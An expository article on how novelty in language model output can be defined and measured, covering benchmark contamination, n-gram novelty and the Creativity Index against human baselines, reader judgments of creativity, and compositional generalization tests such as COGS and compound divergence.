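# What counts as new for a language model trained on much of the internet

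## What is in dispute when a model's output is called new

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its estimates are based on a training corpus, a body of text and other data that, for the largest models, includes much of the public internet. People use these models to write poems, software and mathematical proofs, and they disagree about whether any of the output is new. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what "new" means. A sentence nobody has written before is new, and so is a theorem nobody has proved before, but a program that constantly produces new sentences may never come close to producing a new theorem.

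The argument over whether a machine can produce anything new is much older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote in Note G (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology) that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its purpose was to help them use what they already knew.

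Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered two variants of this objection. The first is that a machine never does anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect of them.

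The modern slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how probably those forms combine and with no reference to meaning ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People have since used the phrase in arguments about originality as well as meaning. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the US research organization RAND, contrasts the parrot view with the view that the same systems show "sparks" of general intelligence. It says the debate is repetitive partly because there is no compelling definition of intelligence, and it calls "novel" fuzzy and subjective too.

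### How a language model comes to produce a sentence

Developers first cut the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

During pretraining, a program takes stretches of the corpus and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The loss measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. By the end of pretraining, the model has learned spelling, grammar, many facts and the conventions of genres such as the sonnet, and it has memorized some passages word for word.

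Probabilities for single tokens multiply into a probability for a whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The formula yields a value for any string at all, including strings that are nowhere in the corpus. Statisticians treat the corpus as a sample from a wider probability distribution, the training distribution, and pretraining fits the model to that distribution by way of the sample. So a text can be missing from the corpus and still be perfectly ordinary under the training distribution. Most emails that move a meeting to Thursday are like this.

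To generate text, software runs the function on a prompt, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the function again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of drawing unlikely ones. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can produce a different poem on every run.

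A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a request, so developers train it further with feedback. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three steps. First, people write answers to sample questions, and the model trains on those answers. Second, people rank alternative answers, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Third, developers tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the results, so people don't need to rank them.

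This further training makes it harder to describe the model as only imitating its corpus, because what it is likely to write now also depends on what earned a high score. That does not necessarily make the output more novel. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite evidence that tuning on human preferences makes it less diverse. The further training also includes example answers, which a search of the pretraining text would miss.

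### Why a held-out test item used to count as new

For a long time, machine learning researchers could easily know that a test item was new to a model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the field's method to the simple trick of splitting the data into a training set and a test set. A researcher with 10,000 labeled photographs might train a model on 8,000 and hold back 2,000. Because she had split the data herself, she knew that none of the 2,000 had been used in training. Both sets came from the same source, so the model's score on the test set estimated how well it would do on other photographs of the same kind. Shared tests of this sort, called benchmarks, became the basis for what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, that a new method is justified largely by beating the best earlier score.

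Testing on held-out items still works where researchers control the source. In *ABD* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, a model proposes a formula to fit a set of small artificial worlds, and the researchers then check the formula on further worlds that they draw independently from the same generator. Each further world is new to the model but of the same kind as the worlds it was given. Held-out items were only ever supposed to be new in this fairly limited sense.

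A score on held-out data can also overstate how well a model handles new material. Google pointed out in a blog post on machine learning competitions that once a team adjusts its model in response to that score, the model depends on the held-out data, and the score can keep rising while true performance does not. A split can also leak from the start. *KinyaMed* (2026) reports a test set of 114,321 rows, none of which appeared word for word in the training data. But every row used a phrase that did appear there and that indicated the label, so a model could score well by recognizing the phrase. The project's records had listed this overlap since the first version, but people had looked only at two other overlap figures, which really were zero.

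Developers of language models usually gather text from the web first, and other people write the tests afterwards or take them from exams that were already online. There is therefore no split between training and test data. A question on a public page may enter the next training corpus with its answer, and the model may then answer correctly from recall. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training corpus. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, publishes 30 of its questions and keeps 112 private to guard against this. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps every scored item private. Even that protection is incomplete, because testing a company's model means sending it the questions, and *M-GATE* sends its questions to some models under the provider's standard terms.

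Scores alone rarely settle whether contamination has happened. Across all the models in *AusClinBench*, accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones, and only 7 of the 28 models did better on the public set. Leakage should raise scores on the public questions, but those questions may be harder, which could hide some of the effect. *AusClinBench* states explicitly that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

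Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data to check whether something is new to it, because many developers do not disclose what they trained on. Bender and colleagues warned of a further problem, "documentation debt", in which a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The developer may then not know what is in it either. Researchers used to infer that a model had not seen a test item because they had held it out of the training data, but for most models and most tests, nobody is in a position to say that the item was held out.

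### What a claim of novelty has to fix

Without a clean split between training and test data, anyone who calls an output new has to say what they mean. Suppose a company launches a phone, and a user asks a model for a sonnet about it. The model's developers finished collecting its training data a year before the launch. The model writes fourteen rhymed lines in which a lover praises the phone's bright face and grieves that next year's version will replace it. Whether this poem is new depends on what we compare it with, when we count two poems as the same, whether we require it to be good, and whether we care how the model produced it.

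The reference set is the collection of items an output is compared with. If it is the training corpus, the poem is new almost by default, since the phone had no name when the developers gathered the text. If it is everything online this morning, the poem could easily not be new, because other people may have sent the same model the same request and posted the results. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, argues that novelty exists only relative to some group or history, and compares van Gogh with Betty, a New Caledonian crow. Betty made a tool unlike any she had made before or seen another crow make, so the tool was new in her own history, whereas critics measure van Gogh against the history of art. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative if it is new to whoever produces it, and H-creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had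 it before.

Those two standards are closer together for a model trained on much of the web than for any person. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that a text absent from such a model's training data may well be new in history too. The exceptions are texts published after the developers stopped collecting, texts that never went online, and texts the developers left out. Franceschelli and Musolesi also add another possible standard, "B-novelty", for what is new to the beholder, in this case the reader, and perhaps to nobody else. Someone who has never read a mock love poem will find the phone sonnet fresher than a scholar of the genre would.

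Even with the training corpus fixed as the reference set, whether an output is new depends on the sameness test, the rule that decides when two items count as the same. If the corpus contains a sonnet in which a lover praises a bicycle's bright frame and grieves that it will rust, the phone sonnet is still new by the test of identical wording. It has surface novelty, meaning wording that does not occur in the reference set. By a test that counts two poems as the same when they share a form and a central conceit, it is the bicycle poem with different nouns. It lacks structural novelty, meaning a combination, rule, method or concept that the reference set does not contain. The *KinyaMed* test rows also had surface novelty without structural novelty, since no row was repeated but every row contained a repeated phrase. An extreme test settles the question by itself, since the strictest one counts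 a text as new if a single comma has changed, and a loose enough one counts all sonnets as the same.

Psychologists who study creativity normally require more than newness. Runco and Jaeger (2012), quoted by Colin, summarize the standard definition as "originality and effectiveness". Other versions use the terms novelty and appropriateness, and require that the product also make sense, work or have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that many trace the idea to Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, so a program that picked tokens at random would almost always produce strings that nobody had written before, but almost none would be worth reading.

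Appropriateness is relative as well. If the sonnet credits the phone with a keyboard it does not have, it fails as advertising copy but may work very well as a joke at the launch party. Colin says that effectiveness depends on a norm and that the standard definition leaves open who is to judge. Some philosophers reject the appropriateness requirement altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird of a torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose but may, in their view, still be creative. The sonnet can be new without being good, so a reader who goes through a hundred dull sonnets and concludes that models produce nothing new is probably applying the appropriateness requirement without stating it.

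People also disagree about whether it matters how the poem came about. Newton's calculus would count as creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's explanation is that Newton did not copy. Other philosophers require the process to be surprising or unplanned, or require an agent to have carried it out, and they have reached no consensus. Those who require an agent can point out that a person might call an arrangement of stones on a beach creative, but would take the word back on learning that the waves had made it.

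For a model, the user's part in the process matters too. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider poems about mathematical theories, and suggest that an outside reader is probably surprised by the idea of putting such theories into verse, which came from the user. The phone sonnet's novelty can be discounted in the same way, since the user supplied both the phone and the form. The user did not supply the lover or his grief. The model might have taken them from the bicycle poem and changed the nouns, or it might have produced the same fourteen lines without ever training on that poem. On Kronfeldner's condition, the lines could be original only if the model had not trained on the poem, and a reader cannot tell that from the lines alone.

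## New wording: matching output against the training text

Anyone who has the training corpus can use a program to check whether the lines of the phone sonnet appear in it. The usual method is to split the output into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and look up each one. A text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that the corpus does not contain. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, give an example with letters in place of words. If the corpus consists of "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", one of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples, and both runs of four. Novelty goes up with n because any run that contains a new run must also be new. A percentage of novel n-grams therefore means little unless we know n, and for large enough n almost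 any text scores close to 100%.

### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for each lookup would be too slow, so researchers sort it first. For example, the text "to be or not to be" has six stretches that start at a word and run to the end. In alphabetical order, they are "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be". Sorting puts the two that begin with "to be" next to each other, and it does the same for all the occurrences of any other phrase. A suffix array is the list of starting positions in this order. To count a phrase, a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the count from their positions in the list. It finds each entry by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a printed dictionary, so each search takes only about 43 halvings even with ten trillion entries.

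*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes suffix arrays built for public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation page lists corpora of up to 4.6 trillion tokens, including the training data of several OLMo models. Unusually for language models, outsiders can inspect the data used to train them.

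Fast lookup takes a lot of storage. The suffix array and the tokens together take 7 bytes per token, about three and a half times the size of the tokenized text alone. Merrill and colleagues use a kind of graph whose lookup time does not grow with the corpus, but it takes 29 bytes per token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine, but a lookup can take several seconds.

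### Why long phrases are nearly always new

A corpus of 10¹³ tokens has at most 10¹³ places where a 20-gram can start, so it holds at most 10¹³ different 20-grams. A writer might plausibly produce many more. Suppose, for illustration, that each token carries 3 bits of choice, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Twenty tokens then carry 60 bits, so there are about 2⁶⁰, or 1.15 × 10¹⁸, typical 20-grams. Even if every position in the corpus started a different one of these, the corpus would hold only about one in 115,000 of them.

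So nearly all the 20-grams in any freshly written text must be new. Even an email that moves a meeting to Thursday contains new ones once it gets beyond its stock phrases. On these assumptions, the number of plausible runs overtakes the number of positions in the corpus at 14 or 15 tokens. In practice most runs stop matching sooner, probably in part because a corpus repeats common phrases and so holds far fewer different runs than it has positions. Liu and colleagues took human-written documents that were not in a corpus of 360 billion tokens, and at each token they measured how much of the preceding text the corpus contained word for word. The median match was six tokens long.

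The balance point depends heavily on the figure of 3 bits per token. At 1.5 bits, it would be about 29 tokens. A model's writing may well be more predictable than a person's. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model continued a human author's story, and the same model then measured the uncertainty of both its own continuation and the author's. The paper reports significantly lower uncertainty for the models' continuations. We should therefore expect somewhat longer matches in model output than in good human prose, even if the model has memorized nothing.

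### Human writing as the baseline

Almost any text counts as new at large n, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of human writing of the same kind. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) made the first thorough comparison, using a set of tests called RAVEN on four kinds of model. The models were tiny by today's standards. Three had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web text. The researchers gave each model the opening of a document it had not trained on and had it write about a thousand more words. The baseline was the human author's own continuation.

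The models produced new short runs of words less often than people did. In the Wikipedia data, 6% of the human bigrams (pairs of words) were new, against 2% to 3% for the models. For trigrams, the figures were 31% against 17% to 22%. Beyond six words, the models produced new runs more often than people did. But GPT-2 sometimes reproduced a training passage of more than a thousand words, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that this happens with passages that occur many times in the corpus.

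RAVEN also tested whether the grammar was new. Software parsed the sentences, and 74% of those from one model, Transformer-XL, had an overall syntactic structure that no training sentence had, so the model was not just slotting new nouns into memorized sentence frames. But the human baseline was 76%, so a new sentence structure is about as ordinary as a new 20-gram. GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness", and 96% of its coinages were well formed. McCoy and colleagues warn against guessing whether a word is new. They checked 92 verbs for mistaken past tenses such as "becomed" and "teached", which linguists had assumed a learner would never come across, and GPT-2's training data contained the mistaken form of every one.

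Merrill and colleagues repeated the exercise at a larger scale with Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens. For short runs, they found the opposite of RAVEN, with 8% of the largest model's bigrams new, against 5% in human text. For runs longer than four tokens, the model's text was less novel than human text. Of its 10-grams, 93% were new, against 98% in human text. One caption in the paper has this reversed, which contradicts the paper's abstract and percentages. Larger models also repeated more. The average length of the match ending at each token rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human text. Many of the long matches were software licenses and boilerplate code, including one run of 64 tokens that appears 45,000 times in the Pile.

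Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and the data may explain the conflicting results for short runs. The sampling method could also account for much of the difference. McCoy and colleagues limited their models to the 40 most likely words at each step, which excludes the unlikely words that make new bigrams. The main Pythia results come from ordinary sampling with no such limit. When Merrill and colleagues did restrict the choice, novelty fell at every length. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, only 71% of Pythia's 10-grams were new.

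For long runs, the most likely explanation is the choice of human text for comparison. Merrill and colleagues first used held-out documents from the Pile, and 25% of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Their version of the counting argument, which assumes at least 1.8 bits in nine tokens out of ten, implied that almost every run of 23 tokens or more should have been new. They concluded that copies of the held-out documents had leaked into the training set, and switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. Pythia's text had looked more novel than the held-out documents at every length, but it looked less novel than the newer human text for runs longer than four tokens. RAVEN also used held-out text as its baseline, so similar leakage may have made its models look more novel than they were.

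In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) applied this comparison to commercial chatbots. They did not have the training data, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text, a method that can only underestimate the copying. They measured how much of each answer lay inside a string of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words) that appeared word for word in that text. The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. It was highest for explanatory writing and exceeded 27% for encyclopedia entries. Half of the short stories written to prompts from a Reddit forum contained no such string.

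Some of that overlap comes from the conventions of a genre, but probably not all. When Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that the training data could have covered as for later ones. The human texts, all posted after the models' training data ended, had a median overlap of zero in every category. One human average was high, at over 7% for film reviews, because some reviewers had plagiarized.

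### The Creativity Index

A separate percentage for every n is awkward to compare. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine them into a single score, which they call the Creativity Index. It starts from L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that lie outside every matching run of L words or more:

U(L) = (words outside all runs of at least L words that occur in the reference corpus) ÷ (words in the text)

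The Creativity Index is the sum of U(L) over a range of values of L. Suppose a ten-word sentence begins with seven words that occur together in the corpus and has no other match of five or more words. For L = 5, 6 and 7, three of the ten words lie outside the match, so U is 0.3. From L = 8 on, the match is too short to count, so U is 1. The sum from L = 5 to L = 12 is 5.9 out of a possible 8. Researchers still use the measure. *One Model, Many Modes* (November 2026) averages L-uniqueness over the same range, but compares text with a pool of other model responses instead of the web.

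Lu and colleagues compared the output of five models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, with published novels, popular poems and famous speeches, using RedPajama's 900 million web documents as the reference corpus. The index was higher for the human writing than for the models' output by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, or 66.2% on average. In three models tested before and after training on human preferences, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, this training lowered the index by 30.1%. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

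Lu and colleagues used text by professional writers and say they did not set out to test mediocre human prose. Some things that have little to do with creativity also raise scores on the index. Classic literature scored 21.6% above young adult fiction, but some of it is in older English, which is harder to piece together from modern web text. The index has the opposite bias for commercial models, making them look more original than they are, because a search of public text misses matches with their private training data.

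Later results conflict on the effect of assistant training, and one also conflicts with earlier findings on human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared human text with continuations by base models (pretraining only) and by assistants in five kinds of writing, using an index built on an expanded RedPajama. In all five, human text overlapped with the corpus most and assistant text least. The gap was widest where the corpus included sources close to the texts under test, such as scientific abstracts and news, so some of the human overlap may come from related documents. Lu and colleagues had guarded against this by removing any document that copied or quoted the human text before they searched. Related documents do not obviously explain why base models overlapped more than assistants, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found.

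### Adding quality to the measure

More random sampling produces more new n-grams. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) reports that pushing a model away from its probable continuations roughly doubled the number of 4-grams absent from the training corpus, though the test used only three prompts. McCoy and colleagues had already found that every setting that raised novelty also lowered their measure of quality.

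Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, build this trade-off into the score. Their originality, o, is the share of n-grams that are absent from the model's own training data, with n at 4, 5 or 6. Quality, q, is a rating between 0 and 1 from another language model, GPT-4o. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

novelty = 2oq ÷ (o + q)

The harmonic mean of quality and originality stays close to the lower of the two. A line of verse with quality 0.9 and originality 0.1 scores 0.18, while a line with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. Padmakumar and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo models on endings for simple stories, single lines of poetry and practical puzzles that call for unusual uses of household objects. The base models generally scored below the human reference answers. The best of them, OLMo-7B, fell short by an average of 8% on stories, 30% on poetry and 39% on the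 puzzles. Raising the temperature improved the score up to a point, after which quality fell faster than originality rose.

Larger models did better on this measure, whereas Merrill and colleagues had found them less novel. The two results are compatible, since most of the improvement came from higher quality. Padmakumar and colleagues directly contradict Lu and colleagues on assistant training. The assistant version of OLMo-7B was more original than the base version on all three tasks, and on poetry the share of unseen 5-grams rose from 41% to 71%. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's actual training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web corpus. However, they had only one pair of models to compare.

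*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers find new wording creative. The researchers paid 26 professional writers to read passages closely. In the main study, half of the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged short expressions one at a time, counting an expression as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original to them. The preprint reports 8,618 judgments, including a small follow-up with two commercial models, while the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference gives 7,542. Both versions report the same main result, that about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative.

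That figure is less damning than it sounds. The writers marked only 7% of expressions as original, so most expressions of any sort were bound to fail. The odds that the writers judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty, but it is still a poor substitute for their judgment. It also misses good writing made of common words, since a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average on it. One of the lowest-scoring was a line from a *New Yorker* story, "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a couple's estrangement.

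Models also seem to have more trouble than people making new wording fit its context. In the OLMo passages, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context, but human writing showed no such tendency. In the follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase scored very high for n-gram novelty, but a reader rejected it as out of place. The odds that an expression would be judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human writers. Each model supplied only five passages, and much stronger models have appeared since.

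Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared the Creativity Index with readers' ratings of 100 human stories and 100 by five language models. The readers weren't told which were which. The correlation between the index and rated creativity was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Story ratings are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but the same readers' ratings of how elaborate the stories were had a correlation of 0.29 with a different automatic measure. The readers' creativity ratings did not differ significantly between human and machine stories, so an index that scores human writing far higher was unlikely to match their ratings.

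Their results also make the quality score in the harmonic mean look less reliable. When Tutone and colleagues had a language model rate the stories, it gave every machine-written story the maximum for creativity and for originality. Padmakumar and colleagues checked their own judge against people and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.62, but they asked it to rate narrower things, such as coherence and whether a poem used the requested device. Language models may be poor judges of creativity even if they can judge adequately whether a text does what was asked.

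### Random words, a paraphrase and a quotation

Strings of random words get the best possible novelty score because they are almost always new, even though they are almost never worth reading. Merrill and colleagues note that even the word "n-gram" four times in a row is a novel 4-gram relative to one large corpus. Taking the harmonic mean of novelty and quality excludes such strings, because the mean is zero when quality is zero, but it excludes them entirely because of the quality rating and not the word matching.

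A close paraphrase is harder to catch. If someone replaces every fifth word of a well-known speech with a synonym, no run of five original words survives. Unless the altered phrases match something else, the speech gets the highest possible Creativity Index, although it has no new ideas and hardly any new sentences. Lu and colleagues anticipated this with a second version of the search that also accepts near matches. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and counts two phrases as the same if the numbers for their words are close enough.

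Including near matches raised the human lead in novels from 52% to 102.5%, so some of the models' prose that had looked new was paraphrase. The drop from training on human preferences shrank from 30.1% to 8.9%, which suggests that this training narrowed the models' phrasing more than their content. This search still works phrase by phrase, so it would probably not connect the phone sonnet with the bicycle sonnet, which share a conceit. Comparing two proofs that use the same idea requires still other methods.

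Quotations can make the test fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is asked for a headline about a recall of spoiled Danish cheese and writes "Something is rotten in the state of Denmark". The corpus contains that line many times, so the headline has no surface novelty. Yet it is a decent joke, and if nobody had made it before, the pairing of the line with the cheese would be new. Removing the documents that quote the line, as Lu and colleagues do when they score famous authors, doesn't help, because the headline would then score as highly original and the model would get credit for Shakespeare's words.

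A long match is therefore more informative than the lack of one. By the counting argument, two people almost never independently write the same hundred words of free prose, so a match of that length nearly always has a common source. Whether it also proves that the model trained on one particular document is a separate question. The lack of a match rules out only word-for-word copying from the searched text. The evidence from RAVEN and Pythia is enough to reject the idea that models mostly recite passages from their training data. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they stitch fragments together, because a program that pasted together four-word fragments of other people's sentences would also produce 10-grams that are nearly always new.

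## New structure: combinations, rules and concepts

A reader would immediately connect the phone sonnet with the bicycle sonnet, because both make the same joke in the same order. To judge whether the phone sonnet's structure is new, we have to break both poems into parts and compare how the parts fit together. A structure can be new in several ways, some much more modest than others.

The least novel kind of new structure is a known rule with new fillers, as when the phone sonnet puts a phone where the older poem had a bicycle. A new arrangement of known parts is a little more novel. Love sonnets and product recall notices both exist, but a recall notice in the form of a love sonnet might be the first of its kind. A writer can also apply a known rule to its own result more times than anyone has before. Stories within stories are common, but a story nested nine deep may be new.

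A new rule is a larger change. For example, a poet might decide that each line must be a syllable shorter than the last because the phone's battery is running down, a rule no earlier poem has used. A new concept can reorganize a subject. The concept of a group let mathematicians see that rotations of a square, shuffles of a deck of cards and the addition of integers all obey the same few laws, and prove things about all of them at once.

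The list runs from small changes to large ones, but the later kinds are not always harder to produce, and the boundaries between kinds are debatable. For example, someone could equally call the battery poem a new arrangement of two old ideas, counting syllables and counting down.

### Compositional generalization

People understand sentences they have never heard by combining words they know according to rules they know. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Researchers call this ability compositional generalization. To test a model for it, they need a training set that contains all the parts but leaves out certain combinations.

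Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built such a set from a small formal grammar of English. The model reads a sentence and translates it into a logical form that spells out who did what:

A hedgehog ate the cake → *cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". So x₂ is an act of eating, its agent (the one who does it) is the hedgehog, and its theme (the thing it is done to) is the cake.

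The training set has only one sentence with a hedgehog in it, and there the hedgehog is the subject. Thousands of other sentences show other nouns as both subjects and objects. The test then includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", for which the right answer is:

*baby(x₁); *hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

A model that has learned a general rule for objects, and has learned that "hedgehog" is a noun, has learned enough to handle "hedgehog" as an object. COGS has 21 kinds of gap like this, with 1,000 test sentences for each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a new role or construction. In one, a kind of phrase that describes only the object in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", describes the subject in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". In the other two, the test sentences are more deeply nested. Training sentences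 have at most two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have between three and twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained small neural networks only on COGS. The networks got 96% to 99% of new sentences right when these were of the same kind as the training set, but only 16% to 35% of sentences that fell in gaps in that set. They did worse on new structures than on familiar words in new roles. The difference was larger for later models of modest size, which reached nearly 90% on familiar words in new roles but stayed near 0% on new structures, according to results cited in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024).

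A simpler notation for the logical forms raised those figures to over 95% and about 10%. Since the English sentences were the same, the original notation must have caused some of the earlier failures, but models still failed most of the structural cases. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare an easy COGS task with one on which no model had made progress, and argue that such differences reflect deep properties of the tasks. A model's failure on COGS may therefore be due as much to the design of the test as to the model's own limits.

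### Compound divergence

Kim and Linzen chose their gaps by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how new the combinations in a test set are overall in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In a good test, the atoms are about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, so that no part is unfamiliar, while the frequencies of the compounds differ as much as possible.

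To compare the two sets, they use a quantity called the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all the items. The coefficient is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with α set to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds:

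atom divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.5 × qₖ^0.5

compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

Suppose that the data consist of four questions about films, in these proportions:

| Question | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed *Inception*? | 50% | 0% |
| Who produced *Goldfinger*? | 50% | 0% |
| Who directed *Goldfinger*? | 0% | 50% |
| Who produced *Inception*? | 0% | 50% |

Each verb and each film appears in half of the questions in both sets, so the atom shares are identical and the atom divergence is 0. If we count each pairing of a verb with a film as a compound, every compound has a share of zero in one of the two sets. Every term in the sum is then zero, and the compound divergence is 1, the highest possible.

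Now suppose that each set contains a few of the other set's questions, so that the shares are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% in training and the reverse in the test. The atoms still match perfectly. The compound divergence drops to 0.15, whereas with α at 0.5 it would be 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose the low value of α because they wanted the measure to depend mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, and much less on how often.

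In the real measure, the atoms are the rules of a program that generates questions, and the compounds are the ways those rules combine. The compounds are weighted to avoid counting overlapping combinations twice. Keysers and colleagues used 443 such rules to write 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each with a matching database query. They split the data in different ways and trained three kinds of network to turn questions into queries. On random splits, the networks got 97% to 99% right. On the splits with the highest divergence the researchers could achieve, about 0.7, the networks got only 15% to 19% right, even though the training sets had about 96,000 examples. The most common mistake was leaving out part of the question, such as the adjective "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

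They repeated the test on SCAN, an older benchmark in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Accuracy fell from about 100% to between 1% and 6%. The networks had not learned the rules that generated the data, although they could handle new sentences that resembled their training examples.

### When pretraining supplies the missing combinations

All these networks started with no knowledge of English. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, reported that pretrained models did significantly better on both COGS and SCAN than models trained from scratch. But web text certainly includes sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so pretraining supplies the combination that the COGS training set leaves out.

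In a 2022 paper with Paul Smolensky, Kim and Linzen call this problem uncontrolled lexical exposure. They compare it to testing whether children can form plurals by asking about "slug" instead of an invented word like "wug". A child who answers "slugs" may have heard the word before. The researchers took T5, a model pretrained on a trillion tokens of English web text, and trained it further on COGS. With the original words, its accuracy on the test gaps was 83%. They then replaced words such as "hedgehog" with made-up strings such as "bahufowu", after searching the pretraining text to confirm the strings weren't there. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%.

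A harsher version replaced the words with new vocabulary entries, so the model did not even have familiar letters to work from. Accuracy fell to 32% at best and 6% at worst. For a smaller T5 tested this way, pretraining lowered the score from 75% to 28%.

The drop with made-up strings seems to reflect a general difficulty with strange words. T5 had no more trouble with "bahufowu" as an object than as a subject. Made-up strings lowered its accuracy from 97% to between 70% and 78% in roles that the COGS training set had shown, and its accuracy in new roles was similar, at 74% to 80%. With the new vocabulary entries, T5 did have trouble with new combinations. Its accuracy was 38% to 79% in familiar roles and only 7% to 37% in new ones.

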